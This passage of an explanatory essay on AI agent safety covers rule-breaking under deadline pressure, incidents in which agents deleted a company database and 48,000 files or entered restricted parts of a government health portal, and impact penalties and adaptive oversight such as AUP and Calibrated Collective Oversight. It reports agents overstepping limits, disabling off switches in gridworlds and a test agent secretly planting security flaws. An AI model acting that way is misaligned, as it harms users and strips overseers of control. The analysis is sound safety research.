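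In Jiang and colleagues' model, the pressure on an agent depends on the ratio of remaining work to remaining time, W_t / r_t, which rises only if the agent falls behind. Suppose an agent has six hours of work and ten hours to do it, so the ratio is 0.6. After five smooth hours, one hour of work and five hours of time remain, and the ratio has fallen to 0.2. Jiang and colleagues conclude that pressure grows without limit as a deadline approaches, even if nothing goes wrong, but that would be true only if the remaining work stayed the same. The model therefore gives operators a reason to worry about late jobs, and a generous deadline should reduce the danger. However, the equations are a conceptual sketch, and the experiment didn't measure how rule-breaking changes as the time left shrinks.

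### Incidents in real systems

#### The PocketOS database

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the agent was on a routine task when it found a mismatch in login credentials and deleted a storage volume to fix it. The deletion took nine seconds. Car rental businesses lost access to bookings and customer records in an outage that lasted 30 hours. PocketOS recovered its data two days later.

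The deletion was an instrumental action, since the agent apparently took it to get past an obstacle. The loss of the bookings was incidental harm, because it did nothing to help with the task. The agent also seems to have been wrong about what would fix the problem. Mallett mentions no deadline.

When Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, asked the agent what had happened, it listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote, "I decided to do it on my own to 'fix' the credential mismatch". This explanation is weak evidence about why the agent acted, because a language model asked to explain a disaster produces a plausible explanation from the record available to it, whether or not that explanation matches the actual cause.

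Crane described the incident on X on 25 April and blamed Cursor and the model, among others. Baba Aissa reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (2026) that many people online blamed Crane instead. Both views can be right, since the agent took a step that nobody had requested, and it could do so because it had access to a command that deletes production data. Credentials that didn't allow that command would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent's reasons.

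#### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) describes the agent's task as health research. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises and says its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation.

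The Australian government says the agent accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). OpenAI says the model saw combined health statistics and internal file names, while Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server (Novaknown, *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later*, 2026). Investigators were still examining Albanese's claim in late September. He also said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

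If the agent entered the restricted area to find more data, its action was instrumental to a narrow research task. It is less clear that the agent recognised a boundary and chose to cross it. The portal lets anyone download statistics anonymously, so the agent may have started with permitted requests and continued into the restricted area.

This happened during training and evaluation, which is worrying for another reason. If an agent in training gets a better answer by entering a restricted area, and the grader scores only the answer, training makes the agent more likely to do it again. The developer then has to detect the break-in and penalise it. In this case, OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia.

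#### The 48,000 deleted files

*'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised. At more than 400 files a second, a person watching the screen could not have prevented most of the damage. A short deadline wouldn't have prevented such damage either. In one minute, an agent working at that speed could have deleted more than 20,000 files, and the PocketOS database could have been deleted with 50 seconds left.

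### What a deadline in a prompt can test

A deadline in a prompt is text that the model reads. It doesn't replace the objective the model acquired in training or set the model's time horizon. In PropensityBench, the agent gets 12 turns whether the message mentions six months or 60 minutes, so the deadline doesn't limit the agent's time.

These experiments therefore can't show whether an agent whose objective ends at the deadline would be safer. Drexler and Carlsmith argue that a short horizon weakens the motive for a long campaign to gain power, and these results don't contradict them. To test that claim, researchers would have to train otherwise similar agents with different horizons and compare their behavior, as Farquhar and colleagues did on a small scale with MONA.

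The agents in PropensityBench had a single task and broke an explicit rule to complete it. These results count against the assumption that an agent with one small job will stay within its instructions because it has no larger ambition.

Urgent wording could have this effect in at least two ways. Training that rewards finished jobs may have taught the model to finish at the expense of other things, and urgency makes finishing seem even more important. Or the model may treat urgency as evidence of what the user would permit, since people break rules in emergencies and a good assistant should sometimes do so too. In that case, an agent that books the forbidden flight may have misjudged how much the rule matters to the user. Clearer instructions about exceptions might correct that misjudgment, but they would do less for a model that has learned to put completion first.

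A better test would vary only the time left, keeping the rule, the losses and the sender of the messages the same. The permitted tool would also work some of the time, so the agent would have a realistic choice between waiting and breaking the rule.

### Staged tests and ordinary use

The experimenters built these situations to tempt the agent. In PropensityBench, the permitted tool always fails, and a forbidden one that would work is always available. Ordinary jobs usually have a permitted way to finish. *Task Success Is Not Enough* found a 4.1% rate of unauthorised changes in office tasks. That rate measures something different, but it suggests that the rates in PropensityBench are much higher than an ordinary user would see.

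The tests could also mislead if a model recognises them. It may behave better than usual because it expects someone to check, or it may use a dangerous tool more freely because it has worked out that the tool is fake. Jiang and Tang's results therefore don't establish a lower bound on the risk in real use. They call the results a conservative lower bound because real agents face real consequences, but higher stakes might make an agent more careful, and the researchers chose tasks in which breaking a rule was the most obvious way to succeed.

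Rare situations still matter if agents do enough work. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million jobs a day, and one job in a thousand can't be finished within the rules. If the agents break a rule in 10% of those jobs, which is close to o3's rate in PropensityBench, that makes 100 violations a day. Most would probably be trivial, but the company would have to catch the few serious ones.

The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. PropensityBench and the two pressure papers used models such as o3, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Sehwag and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its use of forbidden tools (a correlation of about 0.10), so the newer models' greater ability is not a reason to assume they are safer.

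### Mistakes and deliberate rule-breaking

An agent can break a rule because it has lost track of the rule or because breaking it helps finish the job. More capable models should lose track of rules less often, but their deliberate rule-breaking may be more dangerous because a better planner finds more ways around a rule.

Jiang and Tang find signs of both forgetting and deliberate rule-breaking. They used GPT-4o to score, from 0 to 5, how far each model's written reasoning acknowledged a rule and then argued for overriding it. The small model Qwen3-8B scored 1.6, and Jiang and Tang think it mostly forgot the rules in long tasks. GPT-4o scored 4.6. The exact scores may be unreliable because GPT-4o graded its own reasoning as well as that of other models. PropensityBench gives stronger evidence that some rule-breaking is not forgetfulness, since its instructions explicitly prohibit the tool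 and the models could identify it as off limits.

Experimenters could test whether an agent uses a forbidden tool as a means to an end or out of confusion by making the tool useless for the task. An agent that then stops using the tool was using it to finish the job, while one that keeps using it at the same rate is probably confused. The PocketOS agent shows that a single action can involve both problems, because it apparently deleted the volume to get its task done and was wrong about what the deletion would achieve.

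### How severe the harm was

None of this harm was catastrophic. The dangerous tools in PropensityBench had no real effects, and the agents in the pressure studies worked in simulated environments. PocketOS got its data back, and nobody has found evidence that the Medicare agent read patient records. The incidents damaged a company's business and a government's trust, but the damage didn't spread.

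The harm was limited by the circumstances, not by the agents' own restraint. PocketOS was able to recover its data. The Medicare portal published statistics, so the files around them were less sensitive than medical records would have been. The same actions could have done far more harm on a system that controls drinking water, or on the only copy of a hospital's records.

PropensityBench comes closest to catastrophic subject matter, because its biology jobs involve tools for work such as modifying dangerous viruses. By the last message, the models had used the forbidden tool in an average of 34.1% of biology jobs, 43.5% of chemistry jobs, 52.8% of self-proliferation jobs and 55.5% of cybersecurity jobs. It is somewhat reassuring that the rate was lowest in biology, where a single mistake could kill the most people. An agent in the real world would also need the skill and the laboratory to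 do the biology work, whereas the benchmark provided the capability as a ready-made tool. The rate was highest in cybersecurity, where agents already have real tools and, as the Medicare incident shows, can already get into places where they aren't allowed.

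## Impact penalties: formula, baseline and weight

Explicit rules, like the ones in PropensityBench, cover only the harms that someone thought to list. Designers can use an impact penalty to cover the rest. The penalty reduces the agent's score according to how much the agent changes the world, so altering a vase or a fire door lowers the score even if no one mentioned it.

### The formula

Armstrong and Levinstein gave the idea its general form:

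U = u − μR

Here u is the score for the task, R is the size of the agent's impact, and μ sets how much impact counts against success. Later researchers usually write λ for this weight and split R into two parts, as Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans do in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*:

reward = task reward − λ × d(s_t, b_t)

The actual state of the world at time t is s_t. The baseline, b_t, is the state the world would be in under some imagined course of events, often one in which the agent does nothing. The deviation measure, d, turns the difference between the two states into a number.

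The warehouse agent gained about three points by taking the fast route and wrecking a fire door. If the wrecked door adds 10 to the deviation, the agent loses 10λ points, so any λ above about 0.3 makes the careful route score higher.

A ban on irreversible changes would also protect the door, but it would forbid changes that a task requires. For example, an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. With a penalty of the right size, the agent won't break a vase to save a few seconds, but it will still break the eggs, because the omelette earns more points than the penalty subtracts.

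Armstrong and Levinstein add that the task score should have a maximum and the penalty should not. Otherwise the agent could accept any amount of impact in exchange for a large enough gain. If the maximum is G and doing nothing scores 0, a plan with deviation d scores at most G − λd, so doing nothing is better than any plan with a deviation above G/λ. The penalty therefore makes a bounded task much safer. The broomstick that kept adding water for a tiny gain in probability would stop after a few buckets, as long as the flooded workshop scored high enough on the deviation measure.

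### Choosing a baseline

#### The starting state

The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. It works if nothing else is changing. Otherwise, the agent loses points for changes it didn't cause. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of the moving hands of a clock. The agent can avoid this penalty by preventing those changes, which researchers call *interference*.

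Krakovna and colleagues tested for interference in a small grid world modeled on a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. Each time the agent acts, the belt carries a dish one square closer to a hungry customer. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and taking the dish off the belt doesn't change how fast it can get there. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the dish under two of the three deviation measures, because letting the customer eat it would count as a change. The third measure had no effect because it gave the maximum penalty whatever the agent did. An agent moving a hospital's patient records by Friday would have a similar reason to stop doctors from adding new ones.

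#### Inaction

The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by taking the dish.

Armstrong and Levinstein define inaction as the agent never being switched on. To give that event a real probability, they imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. People who found the agent off would probably try to start it again, so the designers would have to exclude those later attempts from the comparison. Most experiments use a simpler baseline, in which the agent is on but takes a "do nothing" action at every step.

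*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal test for interference. The test removes the task reward, leaving only the term for side effects. If any behaviour then scores better than following the baseline, the agent has an incentive to interfere. The paper proves that its own method, which uses an inaction baseline, passes this test in any environment without randomness.

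The inaction baseline has a different flaw. It can give the agent a reason to undo its own work, which researchers call *offsetting*. In another of the 2018 tests, a vase travels along a belt and breaks at the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every remaining step. Suppose the deviation is 1 per step, λ is 1, and 18 steps remain after the rescue. The agent loses 18 points if it leaves the vase off the belt, but perhaps only 3 if it puts the vase back to break, and it keeps the 50 points either way. With this baseline, the agent put the vase back under five of the eight penalty versions that Krakovna and colleagues tried.

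An agent with a deadline could arrange in advance for its work to be offset. If a manager marks the work on Friday and the penalty depends on the state of the world a month later, the agent can reduce the penalty by delivering software that runs on Friday and stops working the following week. The world a month later is then closer to what it would have been if the agent had done nothing.

#### Stepwise inaction

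To prevent offsetting, Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*. At each step, the penalty compares the agent's action with doing nothing at that step, given what has already happened. The agent may lose points once for taking the vase off the belt. After that, the vase would stay intact even if the agent did nothing, so leaving it alone loses no more points. With this baseline, the agent left the vase safe under all eight versions of the penalty.

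By 2020, Krakovna no longer favoured the stepwise baseline, because it also discourages useful offsetting. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to go to a shop and opens the front door to leave the house. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase, so people would want the agent to close the door behind it. With the stepwise baseline, the agent loses points for the future broken vase when it opens the door. The broken vase is then part of the baseline, so the agent loses no more points if it walks away and regains none if it closes the door. Krakovna told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that the agent would even lose points for closing it. This happens if the penalty counts every change from the baseline, including a vase that survives.

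None of the three baselines leads to the right behaviour in all three cases:

| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Rescued vase | Open door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the dish away | Leaves the vase safe | Closes the door |
| Inaction | Leaves the dish | Puts the vase back to break | Closes the door |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the dish | Leaves the vase safe | Leaves the door open |

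The agent should close the door, which it opened only to get to the shop, but it shouldn't undo the vase's rescue, because that was the purpose of the job. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the ordinary inaction baseline and building this distinction into the task reward. If the agent earns a point for every step at which the vase is intact, instead of 50 points once, it loses reward by putting the vase back.

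Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of keeping the task complete. Second, many tasks have no single finished state. Third, an agent that keeps earning points after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off. This is a particular problem for a job with a deadline, because the short horizon was supposed to remove that reason.

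They propose using a map of causes and effects instead, so that the agent could undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. Designers would have to know those consequences, which is hard for a goal such as curing cancer, where the benefits include everything the patients do with the rest of their lives. On AXRP, Krakovna considered resetting the baseline each time the agent completes part of its task, but called the idea ad hoc and said there might be no elegant answer.

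#### When doing nothing is dangerous

If an agent driving a car on a motorway does nothing, the car will probably crash. Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty compares every safe turn of the wheel with that crash, so the agent loses points for keeping the car on the road. Krakovna and colleagues add that an agent on a winding road would lose no points for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee also spills in the imagined crash. The ordinary inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

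In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues reply that a baseline only has to represent what happens by default, and that bad outcomes of inaction are not the agent's side effects because the agent didn't cause them. That seems right for a robot crossing a room, but not for an agent in charge of a car or an electricity grid, where failing to act can itself cause harm. Engineers could write a safe default for each of these jobs, such as "stay in the lane and slow down". Lindner and colleagues warn that this takes expert knowledge and a lot of time, and isn't always possible.

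### When to measure the change

Some harm appears long after the action that causes it. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact a moment later. By the time it hits the ground, the stepwise baseline also contains a broken vase, so the agent never loses any points.

The usual remedy is to run two simulations, called *rollouts*. One starts from the world just after the agent's action, and the other from the world in which it did nothing. The agent then does nothing for the rest of both simulations, and the vase breaks in only one of them.

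Turner and colleagues show how much this can matter. In one of their test environments, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables an off switch. If the penalty depended only on how long the agent can stay on, disabling the switch at the first step would count as a change of just 1 without rollouts, because an agent that waited could still disable it at the second step. With rollouts, it would count as 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their usual setting of γ = 0.996. In their experiment, the version of the agent without rollouts disabled the switch.

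Rollouts can also exaggerate harm. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps and then does nothing for the rest of the simulation, so it can't prepare to land. An agent moving hospital records might plan to switch off the old system and then switch on the new one. In the rollout it stops after the first step, so the hospital has no records and the penalty is huge. Simulating what the agent plans to do next would avoid this, but designers would then have to predict the agent's behaviour.

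#### At the deadline or later?

Someone also has to decide how far into the future the simulations run. If they stop at the deadline, the penalty misses everything that goes wrong afterwards, such as the illnesses that appear three weeks after the factory agent dumps its solvent in the lake, or most of the copies a self-copying program makes.

Turner and colleagues compare the two simulations at a single later moment, so their penalty excludes anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues average over all later moments, giving the moment k steps ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ. Permanent harm that starts n steps from now then counts γⁿ times as much as the same harm starting immediately. If each step is an hour, an illness that starts in three weeks is 504 steps away. It counts for only about 0.6% of its full amount with γ = 0.99, but about 60% with γ = 0.999. A small change in γ therefore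 largely determines how much the poisoned lake adds to the penalty.

Measuring later is also a problem because small changes grow over time. Armstrong and Levinstein, who consider comparing the two worlds as much as 50 years on, imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits and partly for that reason votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. If the result is close to a coin toss, a simulation with apricots and one with biscuits will produce different winners about half the time. The agent would then lose points for everything a different government does. Almost any action can have effects of this kind, so harmless plans also get large penalties, and the extra penalty for a harmful plan is small by comparison. A high λ then makes the agent do nothing, while a λ low enough to let it act may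 be too low to restrain it.

Armstrong and Levinstein propose comparing probabilities instead of single histories. If Alice has a 50% chance of winning whether or not the agent is on, the agent's choice of breakfast has no measured impact on the election. Lindner and colleagues like this approach but knew of no working version. It also depends on the agent being unable to foresee the result. If the agent could calculate that Alice would win if it chose apricots, it would find a difference in probability between the two breakfasts, and a good enough forecaster would find such differences everywhere. Designers could leave these effects out of the penalty, but as Krakovna said on AXRP, the agent could then use them on purpose.

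Comparing averages can also hide interference. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should neither stop the person nor break the vase itself. Suppose one agent does neither, while another always stops the person but breaks the vase itself 10% of the time. The vase has a 10% chance of breaking with either agent, so comparing that probability gives both agents the same score.

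A short job makes it easier to compare the real world with the one in which the agent did nothing. On AXRP, Krakovna pointed out that the two grow less alike the longer an agent keeps acting. They are still similar after an hour's work, but nobody can say much about what a factory would be like after five years without the agent that runs it. The solvent takes just as long to act when the job is short, though, so the designers still have to look weeks ahead.

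Designers could score the agent at the deadline using a forecast of later harm instead of waiting to observe it. The agent would keep its short horizon, because its score would not depend on what actually happens after the deadline. But it would gain from anything that made the forecast too optimistic.

### Choosing the penalty weight

Suppose an agent can do nothing, follow a safe plan, or follow a harmful plan that gets slightly more done. The table gives each plan's gain on the task, its measured impact, and its score (gain − λ × impact) at three values of λ.

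| Plan | Gain | Impact | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| Safe plan | 1 | 1 | −1 | **0.5** | 0.8 |
| Harmful plan | 1.5 | 3 | −4.5 | 0 | **0.9** |

The safe plan beats doing nothing if 1 − λ > 0, which means λ < 1. It beats the harmful plan if 1 − λ > 1.5 − 3λ, which means λ > 0.25. The agent therefore chooses the safe plan for any weight between 0.25 and 1.

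Now suppose the harmful plan does just as much damage, but its measured impact is only 1.2. The safe plan beats it only if 1 − λ > 1.5 − 1.2λ, or λ > 2.5, and at that weight the agent prefers to do nothing, so no value of λ makes it choose the safe plan. If designers start with a high weight and lower it, the agent does nothing until λ falls below 1.25, then chooses the harmful plan.

In general, a suitable weight exists only if the safe plan gains more per unit of measured impact than the harmful one. In the first case the safe plan gains 1 per unit and the harmful plan gains 0.5, but in the second the harmful plan gains 1.25. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant where no weight works. An AI system controls production, and its penalty depends on the mass of waste released. One reaction produces a small amount of mostly toxic waste, and another produces more waste that is harmless.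 The agent chooses the toxic reaction, and raising λ eventually makes it shut the plant down but never makes it switch to the other reaction.

A fixed limit on impact can work where a weight can't. If the designers forbid any plan with an impact above 1.1, the agent chooses the safe plan in both cases. But they would have to know to set the limit between 1 and 1.2, and a limit that is too low also rules out jobs like making the omelette.

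#### Why lowering the weight gradually can fail

Armstrong and Levinstein warn against relying on the obvious way to find λ, which is to start so high that the agent does nothing and reduce it until the agent does something useful. Designers might lower λ a million times with no effect, and the next reduction might skip the safe range and land on a dangerous value. In the first case above, if a designer starts at 20 and divides by ten each time, the agent does nothing at 20 and 2, then follows the harmful plan at 0.2. Smaller steps would help only if a safe range exists, and designers can't tell whether one does by watching an agent do nothing.

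Armstrong and Levinstein's deeper worry is that there may be no safe range even with a good measure. The mere news that an AI has done something could affect economic policy and the later development of AI. If the penalty counts those effects, every useful action has a large impact.

Experiments in small grid worlds are more encouraging. Turner and colleagues scaled their penalty so that the agent never reached its goal when λ was above 1, which gave them a sensible starting point. They found that they could apparently lower λ from there until the agent became effective, and that side effects began only at small values. Krakovna said on AXRP that a broad range of weights worked in a test with a box, but that it wasn't clear this would hold in more complex settings.

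In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept whichever gave the best result on a hidden score that counted side effects. Most designers don't have such a score, and one who did could train the agent on it directly. Outside a grid world, designers learn that the weight λ is too low when the agent does something harmful. They can find this out safely in simulation, provided the simulation contains the thing the agent would damage.

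### Adjusting the weight after each loss

In May 2026, Overman and Bayati, in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, proposed letting λ change while the agent works. Their method is called Calibrated Collective Oversight. A main agent gives each possible action a score, U. Several overseers, which can be weaker AI models, also score each action. The penalty, Δ, is the sum of the differences between their scores for that action and their scores for a cautious baseline action. The system takes the action with the highest value of U − λ_tΔ and then observes a loss, ℓ_t, between 0 (no harm) and 1. It updates the weight by the rule

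λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α)

Here α is the average loss the operators are willing to accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. If both are 0.1, a full loss raises λ by 0.09 and each harmless step lowers it by 0.01. Nine harmless steps therefore cancel one full loss, which matches the target of one full loss in ten steps.

The guarantee is that after t + 1 steps

average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/(t + 1)

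where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the system always choose the baseline action. The proof relies on the baseline action never causing a loss. Once λ passes λ̄, losses stop and λ falls again, so it can never rise more than one adjustment above λ̄. Since λ rises whenever losses exceed the target, this ceiling also limits the total excess. If λ̄ is 2, λ₀ is 0, and α and η are 0.1, the average loss is at most 31% after 100 steps and about 12% after 1,000. The result holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary has chosen.

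Overman and Bayati tested the method on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventures with labels for 13 kinds of ethical violation, such as killing, stealing and deception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each covering a different concern, such as honesty or fairness. The baseline action was the one with the fewest violations. The results are averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

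| Setting | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates stayed fairly close to their targets. In the first game, the 15% target cut violations by about two-fifths without reducing reward. In the second, the 10% target cut them by almost three-quarters, but the agent kept only 76% of the reward. Separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations, and those counts determined both the losses and the baseline actions. The experiment therefore shows control over the violations that Sonnet could recognise, which may not be all of them.

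In a second experiment, a coding agent had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in about half of 300 software repairs. With a 5% target, the system accepted a flawed repair 5.0% of the time, compared with 55% with no penalty. But the penalty also cut the share of problems fixed from 29% to 14.3%, close to the 12% fixed under the most cautious option. The adjustable weight did somewhat better than a fixed λ in a grid world where the danger varied with the seasons. The violation rates were almost the same, but the agent earned a reward of 70 with the adjustable weight and 62 with the fixed one.

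#### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits the average loss, which can be low even if the agent never chooses a safe plan. Suppose the harmful plan with a measured impact of 1.2 causes a loss of 1 each time. The system chooses this plan whenever λ is below 1.25 and otherwise does nothing. With a 10% target, it would do nothing about nine times in ten and cause harm the rest of the time. This satisfies the guarantee, even though the safe plan was always available.

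The method also needs losses to appear soon enough to be used. Overman and Bayati prove that if losses can take up to D steps to appear, the bound grows by D/(t + 1). Suppose an agent acts once a minute and its solvent makes people ill after three weeks, so that D is 30,240. A ten-hour job has only 600 steps, which puts the bound far above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Operators could carry λ over between jobs and learn from many of them, as long as the early mistakes were survivable.

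Overman and Bayati say their method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes because it controls a long-run rate. An agent that causes one catastrophe in a million steps has an average loss of 0.0001%, well within any target in their experiments. While nothing goes wrong, the rule keeps lowering λ, much like the designers in Armstrong and Levinstein's warning, and raises it only after a loss. Overman and Bayati therefore recommend combining the method with monitoring that checks each action for extreme risks.

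## Measuring how much an agent has changed the world

If a deviation measure gives a harmful plan a low score, no penalty weight can make up for it. The earliest proposal compares facts about the world with and without the agent. Later proposals compare what the agent could still do.

### Comparing a very long list of facts

Armstrong and Levinstein describe the world by a list of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two possible worlds count as the same if every variable has the same value in both. They call this *coarse graining*, because it ignores finer differences such as the position of each atom. Their measure is

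R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

V_w is the combination of values in world w, X means the agent gets switched on, and ¬X means it stays off. R is therefore the largest difference that switching the agent on makes to the probability of any one combination.

The variables don't have to matter to anyone. The hope is that an agent can't gain great power without disturbing some of them, and that holding them all steady is too hard. Armstrong and Levinstein think the list would need millions, if not billions, of variables for a superintelligent agent. Their definitions can be rough. For example, "closing figures" could mean whatever signal comes down a particular wire, even in a world with no stock exchange. But the list has to leave out anything tied directly to the agent being on, such as its electricity use.

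Because the formula takes the maximum, it gives a large penalty only if the agent makes some single outcome much more or much less likely. Suppose that, without the agent, the world could end up in any of a trillion combinations, all equally likely. If the agent causes the world to end up in one of a trillion completely different combinations, again all equally likely, no single probability changes by more than one in a trillion, so R is almost zero. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions, and adding up the differences over all combinations would give this agent the highest possible penalty.

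Another proposed measure is how much evidence somebody would need, years later, to tell whether the agent had ever run. A nineteenth-century Londoner who left no trace in any record probably had little effect on the world. But a harmless plaque with the agent's name on it would make it very easy to tell that the agent had run.

A list of facts also doesn't show which changes are permanent. An agent that wedges a box into a corner where nobody can get it out may change the box's position less than one that pushes the box across a room.

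### Counting what is still reachable

Reachability measures are about whether the agent can get back. Suppose the fastest route from state x to state y takes N steps. The reachability of y from x is then

R(x; y) = γᴺ

or 0 if there is no route, where γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. The simplest measure of this kind, *unreachability*, is 1 − R(s; b), where s is the current state and b is the baseline. If γ is 0.99 and the agent could put the box back in five steps, the deviation is about 0.05. If the box is stuck for good, it is 1.

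But 1 is also the maximum penalty. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that an agent gets the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Making an omelette requires an irreversible step, so once the agent has cracked an egg, it gets no further penalty for setting the kitchen on fire.

Their alternative, *relative reachability*, averages over every possible state:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

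The sum runs over all states x, and |S| is the number of states. A state adds to the penalty only if it is harder to reach from the current state than from the baseline.

Suppose a room has two vases and nothing else in it can change. The room has four possible states, all reachable while both vases are intact. If γ is 1 and the agent breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is whole, so the deviation is 2/4, or 0.5. If it breaks both, it loses three states and the deviation is 0.75. Unreachability would be 1 in either case.

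This is an improvement, but by the same arithmetic, breaking k vases in a room full of them gives a deviation of 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. Breaking the tenth vase adds less than 0.001, so an agent that has already broken nine has almost no reason to spare it. The increases shrink because the average counts every combination of vases equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about and learning the weights from human feedback, but that would require some of the work the measure was supposed to save.

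They tested the two measures on a box puzzle from the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test worlds that DeepMind released in 2017. The agent has to push a box out of its way. The shortest route leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner, while a slightly longer one leaves it movable. Neither route is strictly reversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. With unreachability, the agent pushed the box into the corner under every baseline. With relative reachability, it nearly always took the longer route, because a box stuck in a corner makes many more states unreachable.

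### Attainable utility preservation

A goal can reward an agent for reaching a state, but also for staying in one or for collecting a little of something at every step. Armstrong and Levinstein had already suggested taking a large set of goals and checking that the agent's existence makes little difference to any of them. *Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, turns a similar idea into a penalty that an agent can calculate at each step.

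Turner and colleagues introduced it in their 2019 paper on conservative agency. The designer supplies some *auxiliary goals*, which the agent never pursues. For each one, Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Later rewards count for less, as usual. If ∅ is the action of doing nothing, then

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

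scale(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Dividing by the scale makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. Otherwise, doubling all those rewards would double the penalty, even though the goals were the same.

Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a vase in the way. One auxiliary goal is to stand by the window, and the other is to put flowers in the vase.

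| Action | Window goal | Flower goal | Scaled penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Break the vase | 10 | 0 | 4/14 ≈ 0.286 | 1.0 |
| Walk round it | 9.8 | 4 | 0.2/14 ≈ 0.014 | 0.9 |

Walking round takes the robot slightly further from the window, which is why that goal drops to 9.8. The robot walks round if

0.9 − (0.2/14)λ > 1.0 − (4/14)λ

This simplifies to λ > 1.4/3.8, or about 0.37. Waiting is the best choice only when λ is above 63, so the safe range is wide.

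Nearly all of the penalty for breaking the vase comes from the flower goal. If both auxiliary goals had been about the window, the robot could have broken the vase without any penalty. Instead of writing goals about vases, Turner and colleagues gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1, and found that five such goals were enough to prevent side effects in one of their tests. Their explanation is that the values of different goals tend to rise and fall together. An action that closes off many states is likely to lower the best available reward for almost any goal, including one that nobody has thought of.

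#### Counting gains as well as losses

AUP also penalises an agent for becoming better at its auxiliary goals, so it covers instrumental actions that relative reachability can miss. If the agent repairing a database takes control of forty idle machines, nothing breaks and few states become harder to reach, so relative reachability gives it little or no penalty. AUP penalises this action because the extra machines would help with almost any auxiliary goal. It also penalises disabling an off switch, because an agent that stays on can achieve more than one that is about to be shut down.

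Turner and colleagues compared several penalties in five gridworlds:

| Test | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP, losses only | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a crate out of a corner | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Avoid bumping into a person | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Leave the off switch alone | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Leave a rescued vase safe | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
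| Let a pallet reach a person | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The comparison somewhat overstates AUP's advantage. Relative reachability failed the vase test because it used the ordinary inaction baseline, and the off-switch test because it counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and also penalized gains. The results are therefore better evidence for those two choices than for replacing reachability with auxiliary goals.

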